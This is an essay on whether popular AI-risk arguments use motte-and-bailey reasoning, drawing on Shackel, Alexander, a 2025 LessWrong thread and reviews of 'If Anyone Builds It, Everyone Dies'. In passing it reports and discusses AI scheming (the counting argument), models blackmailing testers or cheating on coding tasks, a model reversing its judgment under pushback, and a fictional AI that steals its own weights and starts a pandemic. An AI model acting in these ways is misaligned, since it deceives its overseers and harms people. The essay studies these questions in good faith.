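# The motte-and-bailey charge against popular AI risk messaging

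## What a motte-and-bailey is and how to test for one

A motte-and-bailey is an argument in which someone makes an ambitious claim, defends a more modest one when challenged, and then returns to the ambitious one. Critics of popular writing about AI risk say that its advocates argue this way. They say advocates defend the claim that advanced AI could be dangerous, then use the credibility they gain to support the much bolder claim that human extinction is likely or nearly certain and that drastic policy must follow.

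An invented exchange shows the pattern. A campaigner tells an audience that superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) will kill everyone, so governments must ban its development. An engineer asks how the campaigner can be so sure when nobody knows what such a system would be like. "So you think there's no chance of it going wrong?" the campaigner answers. "Even the companies building AI admit it could be dangerous." The engineer concedes that it could be and sits down. On a podcast the following week, the campaigner again says that superintelligence will kill everyone.

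The engineer asked about what will happen, and the campaigner answered only about what could happen. Everything in the reply may be true, but much of the audience probably left thinking that the campaigner had dealt with the objection.

### The castle and the doctrine

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, took the name "motte-and-bailey" from a type of medieval castle. The motte is a mound with a stone tower on it, and the bailey is the land around the mound, enclosed by a ditch or some other barrier. People want to live in the bailey and would build the tower only to protect it. The ditch is enough to hold off a few attackers. When a serious force arrives, the defenders withdraw to the tower, which is dark and dank but very hard to take, and wait there until the attackers give up. Then the defenders return to the bailey.

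In an argument, the bailey is a position that Shackel described as "desirable to its proponent but only lightly defensible". The motte is a position that the proponent can defend but does not much want. People who use the term loosely tend to forget that last condition. A speaker who wants the audience to accept the modest claim, and would be satisfied if it did, is not using a motte-and-bailey.

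Shackel's targets were postmodernist writers. One of his shortest examples is the title of Berger and Luckmann's book *The Social Construction of Reality*. They explain early in the text that they mean the construction of belief about reality. Shackel discusses the French thinker Michel Foucault at greater length. Foucault wrote that truth "is already power", and also that by "truth" he meant a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel replaced every "truth" in Foucault's passage with that definition, and the result was a fairly ordinary set of remarks about institutions.

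The same substitution works on claims about AI. If the campaigner meant "could" all along, the original speech becomes "superintelligence could, with some unstated probability, kill everyone, so governments must ban it." Some listeners would still agree, but most would want to know the probability first.

By 2014 other writers had taken up the idea, and many called it a fallacy or strategic equivocation. That September, Shackel wrote on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog that, strictly, it is neither. A fallacy is an invalid argument, and a doctrine is a body of propositions, so a motte-and-bailey doctrine cannot itself be a fallacy. However, people who hold such a doctrine can use it to commit fallacies. The basic one is to offer the arguments for the motte as if they were arguments for the bailey, and Shackel gave its crudest form as "Motte, therefore Bailey". He thought something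 similar happens when a speaker advances the bailey and falls back to the motte under criticism.

A critic can find "Motte, therefore Bailey" in a single speech or article, as in "Experts agree that AI could cause a catastrophe, so we are all going to die unless governments step in." To show a retreat to the motte, the critic needs an exchange between the speaker and someone who objected.

Shackel considers equivocation, which means changing a term's meaning where the argument needs it to stay the same, one way to build such a doctrine, but not the only way. His example is the sentence "morality is socially constructed". It sounds like radical relativism about right and wrong until the speaker explains that "morality" here means our beliefs about right and wrong. Those beliefs are of course socially constructed in some sense, if only because we learn many of them through language. Shackel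 calls an ambiguous sentence like this, in which a trivial truth makes an exciting falsehood seem plausible, a "Troll's Truism".

"AI is an existential risk" can work in much the same way. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. On one reading, the sentence means only that the chance of such an outcome is above zero, but many listeners will hear that AI is on course to destroy humanity. The campaigner in the invented exchange, however, used no ambiguous word, since "will" and "could" clearly differ in meaning. The campaigner stopped defending one sentence and started defending another, and a critic who looked only for ambiguous words would miss the switch.

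### How the term spread, and how it differs from a straw man

The blogger Scott Alexander did the most to popularize the term. He had been complaining about a tactic in social-justice arguments when a reader told him that the tactic already had a name in a paper. Pollack (2014), in *Motte And Bailey*, quoted the resulting essay admiringly that August. Alexander gave a fuller account in November, in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* on Slate Star Codex. His version is a little stricter than Shackel's because the speaker also misreports what they said earlier. The speaker makes a bold statement, retreats to an obvious one when challenged, claims to have meant that all along, and returns to the bold statement when the argument is over.

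One of Alexander's examples is close to AI. Some people predict with certainty that there will be a "singularity", because the word only means a time when technology is too different for us to imagine. Hardly anyone would deny that technology will get strange. But the rest of the time, he wrote, the same people use the word for a specific scenario of intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly make themselves more intelligent, and predicting that needs much more evidence.

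It is easy to confuse all this with a straw man. In a straw man argument, the critic swaps the opponent's claim for a sillier one that the opponent does not hold, and attacks that. Alexander also discusses the "weak man", in which the critic attacks a silly claim that somebody really does hold but that does not represent the group. In both cases the critic makes the swap, to have something easier to attack. In a motte-and-bailey the speaker makes it, to have something easier to defend. (The vocabulary can trip people up here. A "strong" claim about AI is one that asserts a lot, which usually makes it the weaker position to defend.)

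The Slate Star Codex post points out that two people who know both terms can get stuck, with one complaining of a weak man and the other of a motte-and-bailey. Alexander advises dropping the disputed label and naming the exact proposition under debate, so that it should be obvious when somebody changes the subject. For AI, that means asking, for instance, whether the chance of human extinction from AI this century is above ten percent, instead of whether "doomers" are right.

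### When the accusation is itself an evasion

The main objection to the concept is older than Shackel's journal article. Shackel had presented some of the material at a conference in Windsor, Ontario, as "Two Rhetorical Manoeuvres", and Randy Allen Harris, a professor of rhetoric, responded in *Commentary on Shackel* (Harris, 2003). Harris objected that Shackel, who accused postmodernists of withdrawing to their mottes, was "just as guilty of avoiding a true fight", because he kept retreating to a "siege engine" of his own. Harris thought Shackel read his opponents uncharitably and learned only enough about their views to attack them. He wanted critics to explore such disagreements with more care and respect.

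Twenty years later, Jamal (2023), in *The motte-and-bailey fallacy*, quoted Harris to start a discussion on an online philosophy forum and described why a motte-and-bailey is hard to tell from a straw man. In a motte-and-bailey, a speaker replaces their own bold claim with a safe one, while in a straw man a critic replaces someone else's safe claim with a bold one. Either way, a bystander who comes in late sees two people arguing over which version was the real one, and can't tell which fallacy it is without a record of what the speaker first said.

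Harris's complaint does not show that retreats never happen, and the Berger and Luckmann title suggests that modest texts do sometimes carry ambitious headlines. But Shackel's 2005 article gives Harris some support. It introduces its list of named manoeuvres, half jokingly, as "a vocabulary of dismissal", which is what Harris had objected to.

The LessWrong essay *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* describes the charge from the accused person's side. Its writer accepts that the pattern is real, but cannot remember a discussion that improved when someone brought it up. Suppose a critic says that a community holds some foolish view, and a member responds with links in which prominent people in the community reject it. The critic replies that those statements are just the motte. The member now has no way to rebut the accusation, because the critic takes every moderate statement as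 confirming it. The problem is worse if some people in the community consistently hold the sensible view, others consistently hold the foolish one, and a few slide between the two. The critic can then accurately quote those few against someone who has never switched between the views.

In 2010, the philosopher Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman used Shackel's idea to describe pseudoscientists who switch between versions of a theory and then accuse critics of misrepresenting it. In an essay excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Fallacy Fallacy* (2026), Boudry raises a broader worry, recalling how he came to doubt the value of teaching students to spot fallacies from a list. He writes that fallacies make ideal teaching material partly because they seem so easy to apply.

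The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell uses the term "schmotte-and-bailey" for a mistaken accusation in which critics treat someone's actual view as the motte and invent a bailey to go with it. Chappell defends effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to do more good and to do it efficiently. He mostly wants people to accept the moderate claim that promoting the general good should be one of their life projects. Critics told him online that this was a front, and that his real view was an extreme impartiality with no room for family or country. Chappell answered that he had been advocating the moderate view for years and that his critics had made up the extreme one.

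Chappell proposes two tests for a motte-and-bailey. The first is whether the proponent would be satisfied if you joined them in the motte. The second is whether they need the bailey you attribute to them to meet the commitments of their own view. For his own position, Chappell answers yes to the first and no to the second. He also likes utilitarianism, a more demanding theory, and defends it when that is the topic, but nothing he asks of the public depends on it.

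Suppose a researcher says that AI could be dangerous and asks for more money for safety testing. If the audience agrees and funds the testing, the researcher has what they wanted, and a critic who insists that the "real" message is certain doom has probably built a schmotte-and-bailey. This holds even if the researcher privately thinks doom is likely.

The campaigner from the invented exchange does worse on the first test. If the engineer had said "Yes, it could be dangerous, so let's fund some research", the campaigner would not have been satisfied. The second test is harder to apply. A ban does not obviously require near certainty, so the campaigner may have asserted the bailey without needing it. With eight billion people alive, a five percent chance of killing everyone comes to 400 million expected deaths, and somebody could argue for a ban on that basis. They would then have to defend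 the five percent, and explain why a ban is better than less drastic measures and worth whatever people lose by it.

So the tests are more reliable for showing that someone isn't using a motte-and-bailey than for showing that someone is. Many honest speakers want to establish more than the modest claim, and they do nothing wrong if they argue for the rest.

### Four claims about AI, and what else can shift

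Arguments about AI risk involve more than two positions. Four claims about probability recur, and people often conflate them.

| Claim | Content | What a critic would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, with no probability stated | No plausible route leads to catastrophe |
| Serious risk | The probability is high enough to deserve major effort, for instance a few percent or more | The probability is much lower than that, or the effort would be useless |
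| Likelihood | A catastrophe is more likely than not if development continues as it is | The odds are no better than even |
| Near certainty | If anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone dies | Humans have a realistic chance of surviving it |

The burden of argument shifts from the critic to the advocate as the claims get stronger. A critic can defeat the claim that catastrophe is possible only by ruling out every route to it, which is close to hopeless for a technology that is still developing. If the advocate claims instead that catastrophe is nearly certain, the advocate has to rule out every realistic way of avoiding it. The possibility claim is therefore very easy to defend, and a speaker under pressure will be tempted to retreat to it.

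If the chance of catastrophe is over fifty percent, it is also over five percent and over zero. But learning that it is over zero tells you almost nothing about whether it is one percent or sixty. The inference "Motte, therefore Bailey" fails for this reason. Evidence that catastrophe is possible only weakly supports stronger claims about its probability, so the advocate has to provide further evidence for them.

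The near-certainty claim is not quite at the top of that scale, however, because it is conditional on somebody building superintelligence. A person might think that present methods have a one-in-five chance of ever producing superintelligence, and that if they do, everyone dies with 95 percent probability. Leaving aside every other way that AI could cause a catastrophe, this person would put the overall chance at 0.2 × 0.95, or 19 percent. They can consistently hold something very near the near-certainty claim while rejecting the likelihood claim. A critic who heard them say "if anyone builds it, we all die" on Monday and "about 19 percent" on Tuesday might well think they had retreated, but the first statement is about what happens if superintelligence is built, and the second also accounts for the chance that it never is.

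Falling back to a weaker claim can also be honest. Alexander made this point about effective altruism in *Effective Altruism As A Tower Of Assumptions*, on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten. He pictures the movement's beliefs as a tower, with a basic duty to help others near the bottom and speculative causes, including AI, at the top. The lower floors still stand if the top one is knocked off, so he invites people who reject the top to move down a level and act on what is left. He knows how this sounds coming from him, and has an imagined critic accuse him of a "sneaky equivocation thing". But Alexander is willing to give up the top floor for the sake of the argument, while the campaigner never gave up "will". In the case of AI, refuting near certainty does not refute the claim that the risk is serious, though critics sometimes write as though it does.

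The type of harm, as well as its probability, can change between the motte and the bailey. Extinction means that all humans die. Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. Societies recover from lesser harms, such as a bad accident or a wave of fraud. Suppose someone gives extinction a two percent chance and disempowerment eight percent. They may report the total, ten percent, as their "P(doom)", the usual shorthand for a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe. Anyone who repeats that figure as the chance that AI kills everybody makes the person's estimate of extinction sound five times higher than it is.

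Claims about AI risk can also differ in the cause of the harm. In misalignment, an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend, while in misuse, people deliberately use an AI system to do harm. Evidence that a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen is good evidence of a misuse risk, but it is little help in judging whether a future system would act against its makers. The remedies also differ, since tighter control over who can use a model does nothing about a model with bad goals of its own.

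Policy claims can shift in the same way. A person may agree that governments should fund AI safety research or treat the risk as a priority, without wanting them to prohibit anything. Anyone who counts that agreement as support for prohibition has moved from a motte to a bailey, even if none of the probabilities have changed.

Often several of these change at once. "Terrorists could use AI to make weapons, so we must stop superintelligence before it kills us all" starts with a possible, limited harm from misuse and ends with certain extinction from misalignment and a call for a ban. A speaker would need a separate argument for each step, and might have good ones.

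### What a fair accusation needs

A fair accusation rests on a record of what somebody said and in what order. Five things have to be in it.

1. The same speaker, or a doctrine that the speakers demonstrably share. One commenter on *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* would limit the charge to a single person, within one work or across works that the person means to be consistent. Shackel is less strict, and would also allow criticism of different people who declare their adherence to one doctrine.
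2. Both claims on record, in the speaker's own words and with any conditions attached. If the critic has to infer the bailey from a slogan or a tone of voice, the risk of a schmotte-and-bailey is high.
3. A challenge to the bailey. An author who writes "could" in a newspaper and "will" in a book has so far only said two things of different strength, perhaps to suit two audiences, and perhaps with good arguments for both.
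4. A retreat, in which the speaker answers the challenge by defending only the motte, as if they had asserted nothing else. "I put that too strongly" is a concession. A reply that gives reasons for the bailey is a defence of it, even if the reasons are poor.
5. A later return to the strong claim, with no new argument for it. Somebody who stays in the motte has given up the bailey. Somebody who comes back with better reasons has done what the objector asked for.

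The critic needs to establish the sequence of claims but doesn't need to prove bad faith. Another commenter on the same essay reports slipping between a bold and a safe version of an idea in private thought, more often than is comfortable and usually without noticing. A speaker can sincerely do the same in public.

The speaker's return to the strong claim will often be the hardest part to document, because the critic has to follow the speaker after the argument ends and check that nothing changed their mind in between. A critic who cannot show the return may still have a sound complaint of another kind. A single article can show that its author argues "Motte, therefore Bailey", inferring the strong claim from the weak one. If the strong claim has no good argument behind it, the critic can say so without alleging a motte-and-bailey.

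## A 2025 exchange over whether AI doom is possible or probable

An unusually clear version of the charge appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where many regulars worry about AI risk. On 13 May 2025, David Gross posted *AI Doomerism in 1879*, which said that a Victorian novelist had anticipated modern fears about AI. Commenters argued over what that would prove.

Gross had been reading George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* and found it dull until he reached chapter 17, "Shadows of the Coming Race". In it, the narrator, Theophrastus, argues with his friend Trost, who expects machines to free people from drudgery. Theophrastus has watched a machine at the Bank of England test gold coins and reject the bad ones, and he has heard of another that draws correct conclusions. He asks why machines should not one day feed, repair and reproduce themselves. Once they can, he says, natural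 selection "must drive men altogether out of the field", and the planet may fill with intricate activity but no consciousness. Trost answers that machines are our slaves and cannot outlast us.

Others had raised the idea before Eliot. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) traces discussion of self-reproducing, evolving machines to the 1860s, within a decade of Darwin's *The Origin of Species*. It is also unclear how seriously she meant it. Helen Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the chapter "a very peculiar piece of writing". When Trost demands to know whose premises these are, Theophrastus says that nobody really holds them.

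### From a tension to an accusation

The critic in the comments was Matthew Barnett, a long-standing contributor to the forum. In an April 2024 short post on *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he had written that he was more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists and less inclined to support heavy regulation.

Barnett saw a tension between the claim that somebody foresaw AI doomerism in the nineteenth century and the claim that modern arguments for doom rest on a technical understanding of deep learning, the method behind current AI. He reasoned that if Eliot could foresee the danger without knowing anything about deep learning, the case for doom can't depend on the technical details "in any deep or meaningful way". He suggested that it might depend instead on a feeling that biological life is good and artificial life is bad by default, perhaps because it is cold or lacks consciousness.

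The first person to reply compared this to discounting the Wright brothers' knowledge of aerodynamics because Leonardo da Vinci had believed in flying machines without knowing any aerodynamics. The commenter wrote that "something smarter than us might eventually displace us" is a simple idea, which Alan Turing and others had well before modern machine learning, and that technical knowledge matters afterwards, when people adjust the probability.

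Barnett answered that his opponent was talking about whether doom is possible, and he readily agreed that a Victorian could have seen that it was. He was criticizing the belief that doom is probable, and he later clarified that by "belief in AI doom" he meant the belief that it is more likely than not. He argued that if the main reasons for that belief were available in the nineteenth century, people should stop arguing about deep learning as though their disagreement depended on it.

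Another commenter had defended the simple argument that "building minds vastly smarter than our own seems dangerous", writing that no technical fact about current systems had done more to change their view of humanity's chances. Barnett replied that there seemed to be a motte-and-bailey here. He accepted the weak claim that advanced AI could be dangerous, just as he would accept that aliens or large-scale human cloning might be, because it needs little evidence. He argued that the strong claim, that doom is likely, needs much more. He added that many people who make the strong claim say they have technical arguments for it, such as the counting argument for scheming.

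A "scheming" AI pretends to share its trainers' goals so that it can gain power later. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts a network in small steps until it performs well. The network might perform well because it has the goals its makers wanted, or because it has some other goal and behaves well strategically. According to the counting argument, far more of the possible goals are of the second kind, so training will probably produce a schemer. Barnett had complained elsewhere that Joseph Carlsmith's long report on the subject never clearly defines "schemer", which left him unsure what its probabilities referred to. He asked whether a single lie would make an AI a schemer.

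Eliot's chapter contains nothing like the counting argument. Nobody trains Theophrastus's machines, and they have no need to pretend. They replace humans through natural selection while humans grow idle. Eliot anticipated the conclusion that machines might replace us, but the counting argument for it is much more recent, and the tension Barnett describes exists only if the reasons are old too.

### How much evidence it takes to get from 5 percent to 95

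The first respondent then described the disagreement in terms of priors, the probabilities people give a hypothesis before looking at a particular body of evidence. They thought it unreasonable to start with a very low prior that something smarter than humans would act significantly against our interests. They guessed that most reasonable people with a low P(doom) start at 5 percent or higher and then come down, perhaps because they trust companies to test their systems or expect to be able to switch a dangerous one off. According to a later reply in the comments under *AI Doomerism in 1879*, conceptual arguments that a Victorian could follow might justify a figure above 5 percent, but not one above 50, and definitely not above 90.

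Barnett used similar numbers. If abstract reasoning gets someone to 5 percent and watching deep learning develop raises their estimate to 95, then deep learning is the main source of their concern. If they were already at 95 percent on abstract grounds, their concern did not come from deep learning.

Nobody in the thread calculated how much evidence such a move would take. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Suppose researchers catch a model deceiving its testers, and there was a 90 percent chance of this happening if AI is heading for catastrophe and a 60 percent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5.

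To apply the ratio, convert the prior into odds and multiply:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A probability of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19. The deception result raises those odds to 1.5 to 19, or about 7 percent. Reaching 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1, requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19. Reaching 95 percent, or odds of 19 to 1, requires a ratio of 19 × 19, or 361.

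| Starting probability | Final probability | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | about 53 |
| 5% | 50% | 19 |
| 50% | 95% | 19 |
| 5% | 95% | 361 |
| 5% | 1% | about 5, in favour of survival |

Several observations together could supply the ratio of 361, because the ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Four pieces with a ratio of about 4.4 each would be enough. It would take fifteen pieces as weak as the deception result, and it would be hard to find that many that are independent. We may learn little more from ten experiments in which similar models deceive their testers than from one.

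So someone who puts the probability of doom at 95 percent, mostly because of modern AI, should be able to point to evidence of roughly that combined strength. Someone who was already at 95 percent before deep learning needs to justify that prior instead. Sceptics who accept a starting point of 5 percent and end at 1 percent also need evidence, and it must be about five times as likely if AI goes well as if it doesn't.

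The 5 percent also needs defending. Moving from one in a thousand to 5 percent takes stronger evidence than moving from 5 percent to 50. The first respondent called very low priors unreasonable and said we should be highly uncertain, but offered little to persuade anyone who disagreed. Barnett's comparison with aliens and cloning is useful because presumably few people would start at 5 percent for every frightening technology they can imagine. A defender of the higher prior could reply that companies are actually trying to build AI that is smarter than we are.

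One respondent said that a good understanding of machine learning had not changed their view much in either direction. Large language models had made them somewhat more optimistic, and the trend towards training AI on long tasks had made them somewhat more worried. In the terms above, the combined ratio was close to 1, so the prior accounts for nearly all of their concern. Barnett was right that such a belief doesn't depend on technical details, but this respondent had never said it did.

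### Whether the simple argument is enough

The commenter who found the simple argument compelling saw nothing wrong with relying on it. They wrote that studying current AI to learn whether vastly smarter systems will care about us is a bit like studying beetle neurons to learn whether a modern government will. When Barnett pressed the point about technical arguments, they answered that if someone warned them of a flood, they would want to know how sure the person was of its direction and what the local terrain was like, but would not much care how well the person understood hydrodynamics.

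A third commenter called the risk common sense and borrowed a line from *Alice in Wonderland*, that a bottle marked "poison" is certain to disagree with you sooner or later. (Lewis Carroll wrote "almost certain".) You don't need to know how the poison works, the commenter argued, or to consult Newton before deciding that hitting yourself with a brick is a bad idea. They also accused Barnett of demanding rigour from only one side, since no technical theory of deep learning predicts that the companies' final products will be safe.

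Barnett thought the brick helped his case, because if the worry comes from common-sense intuitions, people should argue about those intuitions.

The analogies show that a person can be justifiably confident without technical knowledge, but they all start from a case in which the confidence is already justified. Somebody has seen the flood coming, the bottle has a label, and people have plenty of experience with bricks. Nobody has experience with superintelligence, and the dispute between Barnett and his opponents is over whether it belongs in the same category as the poison.

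A commenter gave a better answer to his original tension by explaining what deep learning adds to the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of the near-certainty claim. According to the commenter, they think that AI will go well only if somebody has a detailed theory of how to express human values in a form that a machine can optimize, and that deep learning is on track to produce superhuman AI without one. People could have argued for the first premise long ago because it is abstract, but the second is about present technology, so Eliot could not have made it. Both premises are open to dispute, but holding both is not odd. The commenter added that biological aliens much smarter than us would be dangerous for similar reasons, which counts against Barnett's suggestion that the fear is a prejudice against artificial life.

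### If AI is only arriving sooner

Barnett found further support in the announcement of Yudkowsky and Soares's new book, which predicts that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques. He took the reference to current techniques to mean that deep learning was the main reason for their high P(doom). Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky had made these arguments long before deep learning. Barnett replied that Yudkowsky had warned of a significant risk for many years, but had only begun to argue explicitly for a high probability around the time deep learning emerged.

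Garrett Baker, another participant, thought Barnett was confusing the overall probability of doom with the probability of doom if artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can) arrives soon. The overall probability can rise because AGI looks closer, even if the conditional probability stays the same. To show how little the older case relied on deep learning, Baker searched Arbital, a site that holds many of Yudkowsky's earlier explanations. The phrase "deep learning" returned two results, while "utility function" returned five pages.

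Invented numbers can illustrate Baker's point. Suppose a person believes that AGI before 2040 would mean a 90 percent chance of doom, and that AGI after 2040 would mean only a 10 percent chance, because researchers would have more time to prepare. In 2015 this person gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving before 2040, so their P(doom) is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent. By 2025 they have raised the chance of early arrival to 80 percent, so their P(doom) is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 percent. This increase corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 13 and comes entirely from evidence about when AGI will arrive.

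Barnett replied that an earlier date does not by itself make doom more likely. If AGI was going to come eventually and would be equally dangerous whenever it came, learning that it will come sooner should not change P(doom). That is correct, and the earlier date raises P(doom) in the example only because of the gap between 90 and 10 percent. Barnett thought that people who believe in such a gap must regard deep learning as riskier than whatever a slower process would have produced, which would make deep learning central to their argument. But they might only think that there won't be enough time for safety work, whichever method gets there first. Their view would then depend much more on the speed of progress than on the inner workings of neural networks. Baker said as much, with some sarcasm, when he described the advanced technical method involved as extrapolating benchmark scores.

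By this stage Barnett was accusing Baker of misrepresenting him, and Baker was suggesting that Barnett write more clearly. Someone asked o3, an OpenAI model, to judge the dispute, and its answer favored Barnett. Anthropic's model, Claude, reportedly gave the same answer, then reversed it when a user pushed back.

### Who had switched?

Several respondents wanted to know whom Barnett was criticizing. One asked for specific people and public statements. It isn't valid, this person argued, to reason that because someone can believe in doom for a bad reason, those who offer a good reason must secretly hold the bad one. Nineteenth-century optimists surely said that machines were only tools and would always obey us, and nobody would use that to dismiss a modern engineer's technical case for safety. (Trost says almost exactly this in the chapter they were all discussing.)

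Barnett first answered that people were choosing the most foolish reading of his words, as he thought forums tend to do when someone rejects one of their central beliefs. He said he was claiming only that something fairly abstract probably decides whether most "doomers" believe in doom, and that technical arguments were relevant but less decisive. This is milder than his opening comment. A hostile reader could call it a retreat of his own, but he gave reasons for the milder version and did not go back to the stronger one in the thread.

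Barnett eventually named Yudkowsky and Soares, and their organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They are poor examples of people hiding behind a modest claim. MIRI's *The Problem* openly states the bailey, that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Barnett cited no occasion on which they had answered an objection to that claim by defending only the possibility of disaster. Another commenter pointed out that he was treating a line of publicity as a summary of a 60,000-word argument, and asked for any statement in which Yudkowsky and Soares say that their concern rests on something specific to deep learning. Barnett said that he and the commenter were talking past each other, and dropped the discussion.

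The commenter Barnett was answering when he made the accusation is a better candidate. "Seems dangerous" has no number attached, so Barnett was entitled to ask for one, and the reply about the flood did not include one. But the commenter had not said in the thread that doom was more likely than not. They said that further arguments justified more confident concern, though they did not go through them. The record does not show a motte-and-bailey, because the commenter neither stated a bailey nor returned to one later.

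Even the original tension was between claims made by different people. Gross said that Eliot had anticipated AI doomerism, while others, including MIRI on Barnett's reading, had traced their concern to deep learning. Either side could be mistaken without being inconsistent. Six months later, Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) wrote in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there is "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". If so, it is hard to accuse that community of moving between the parts of a shared doctrine, and a critic has to assess each speaker separately.

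Barnett's distinction between possible and probable is sound, and at least one of his opponents conceded that old conceptual arguments could not justify a probability of doom above 50 percent. But the same person thought that more than 5 percent was reasonable, and was "very concerned" despite not believing that doom was more likely than not. This is the serious-risk claim, which fits poorly into Barnett's two categories. He contrasted the belief that doom is more likely than not with the belief that it is "possible and at least a little bit plausible", and so worth worrying about. The second description covers both a person who says 20 percent and a person who says one in a thousand, although the first estimate needs much stronger evidence. It also makes the person who says 20 percent look as if they have retreated to the motte, when they may have been defending their actual view, which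 is the mistake Chappell's tests are meant to catch.

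## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: the title and the argument

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is also the book's thesis, but the text adds a condition. They write that if anybody builds superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", with anything like today's understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They add that they do not mean this as hyperbole, and Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, quotes that line at the start.

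*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states its near-certainty claim in the title, so nobody can accuse Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of hiding it. A motte-and-bailey charge could still succeed if they infer that superhuman AI will kill everyone from arguments that it could, or if they defend only the weaker claim when someone objects to the title.

### How much the condition excludes

Reviewers disagree partly because "anything remotely like current techniques" can cover a lot or a little. In *The title is reasonable*, a LessWrong post defending the book, Raemon (2025) read the thesis narrowly, as applying to AI that is clever enough to outmaneuver all of humanity and that engineers grow through opaque training, without being able to predict how the next system will behave. Someone who expects researchers to understand AI far better by the time AI is that capable doesn't contradict this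 thesis, because it wouldn't apply to AI they understood that well.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that this "feels like a motte and bailey". He described the motte as the claim that everyone would die if people scaled up today's methods and went straight to superintelligence, having learned nothing more. The bailey, in his description, is that everyone will die on our current path unless there is a miracle or a pause of perhaps fifteen years or more. Greenblatt thinks the authors clearly mean the bailey. He expects weaker AI systems to do huge amounts of research before anyone builds superintelligence, and he thinks the methods may look completely different by then.

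Raemon conceded that the phrasing had been "kinda motte-and-bailey-ish". Another commenter, Ben Pace, objected that in a classic motte-and-bailey the motte is a technicality that hardly matters to the bailey, whereas most people have never heard even the narrow warning about AI. He conceded when someone pointed out that Greenblatt had just explained why the two claims were so different.

Greenblatt criticized a defender's reading of the book, but a safety researcher who once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares found a similar problem in the text itself. The researcher's review said that they often state the thesis with its condition, but also frequently state or imply it without one. The unconditional version needs a further premise, that nothing likely to happen before superintelligence will change the outcome. By then, researchers might have decades more experience and help from fairly powerful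 AI. The reviewer believes Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that none of this matters, but says they almost never discuss it in the book. The reviewer recommends the book to general readers, and would have supported a thesis that humanity's survival is very uncertain.

### What the reviewers thought was missing

Yudkowsky and Soares must first show that training will give a superintelligence goals its makers did not intend. They rely heavily on a comparison with evolution, which selected humans for reproducing but produced people who invented birth control. Barnett and colleagues wanted evidence from real AI systems. In the chapter that makes the main case for misalignment, they counted about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an invented AI named Mink, but found almost no empirical research. The book's online supplement does list real incidents, such as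 models that blackmailed people in tests or cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that these vices are very human and therefore poor evidence of alien motives. They also reject the comparison with evolution, because evolution can adjust only an animal's genes, while training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network.

(They are not neutral reviewers. Their essay begins by saying that critics accuse their own work of putting the world in danger.)

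The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a milder version of the same complaint. He thought the evolutionary comparison was a fair way to build intuition, but not decisive unless the book dealt with the differences. For instance, AI developers are deliberately trying to produce friendly behavior across many situations, whereas evolution had no goal. He often felt that the book showed a scenario to be possible and then treated it as certain, which is the "Motte, therefore Bailey" pattern, though he didn't call it that.

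In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares answered the demand for evidence. He imagined a country that tests a would-be dictator by putting him in charge of a village for a week. A tyrant and a decent ruler would both behave well, so the country would learn very little. Similarly, he said, today's AI would seem helpful whether it cared about the right things or about strange things that happened to overlap with them in training.

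If Soares is right, the likelihood ratio for helpful behavior is about 1, so that behavior supports neither the sceptics nor his own near certainty. He has to base his confidence on theory, the comparison with evolution, and the cases in which models misbehave, and the reviewers found these weak.

A second gap concerns the moment when AI becomes powerful enough to win. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and that those methods must then work the first time on a system that could. In *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier says this argument depends on "fast takeoff", a rapid jump from subhuman to superhuman ability. If AI improves more gradually, researchers can learn from each system before they build the next, and they get more than one attempt. Collier worries about superintelligence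 herself and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's older writings make a coherent case, but she found that in the book they give fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and never defend it.

Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of her review that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. Soares similarly told Clearer Thinking that AI improving itself is plausible but "not central at all" to their argument. They have a point, because even gradual progress would include a first system that could defeat humanity. The more important question is whether the lessons from weaker systems would still apply to that one. Barnett and colleagues think they would, since OpenAI made its language models far more controllable by releasing them, watching for problems and fixing them. Yudkowsky and Soares say they wouldn't. Neither side has tested its view on a system capable of taking over the world,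 so there is little basis for confidence in either.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) also questions whether a hostile AI would succeed. Three chapters of the book tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the planet in power plants. Kraus points out that people could strengthen each obstacle Sable gets past. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could tighten security, and other AI systems could watch for signs of scheming.

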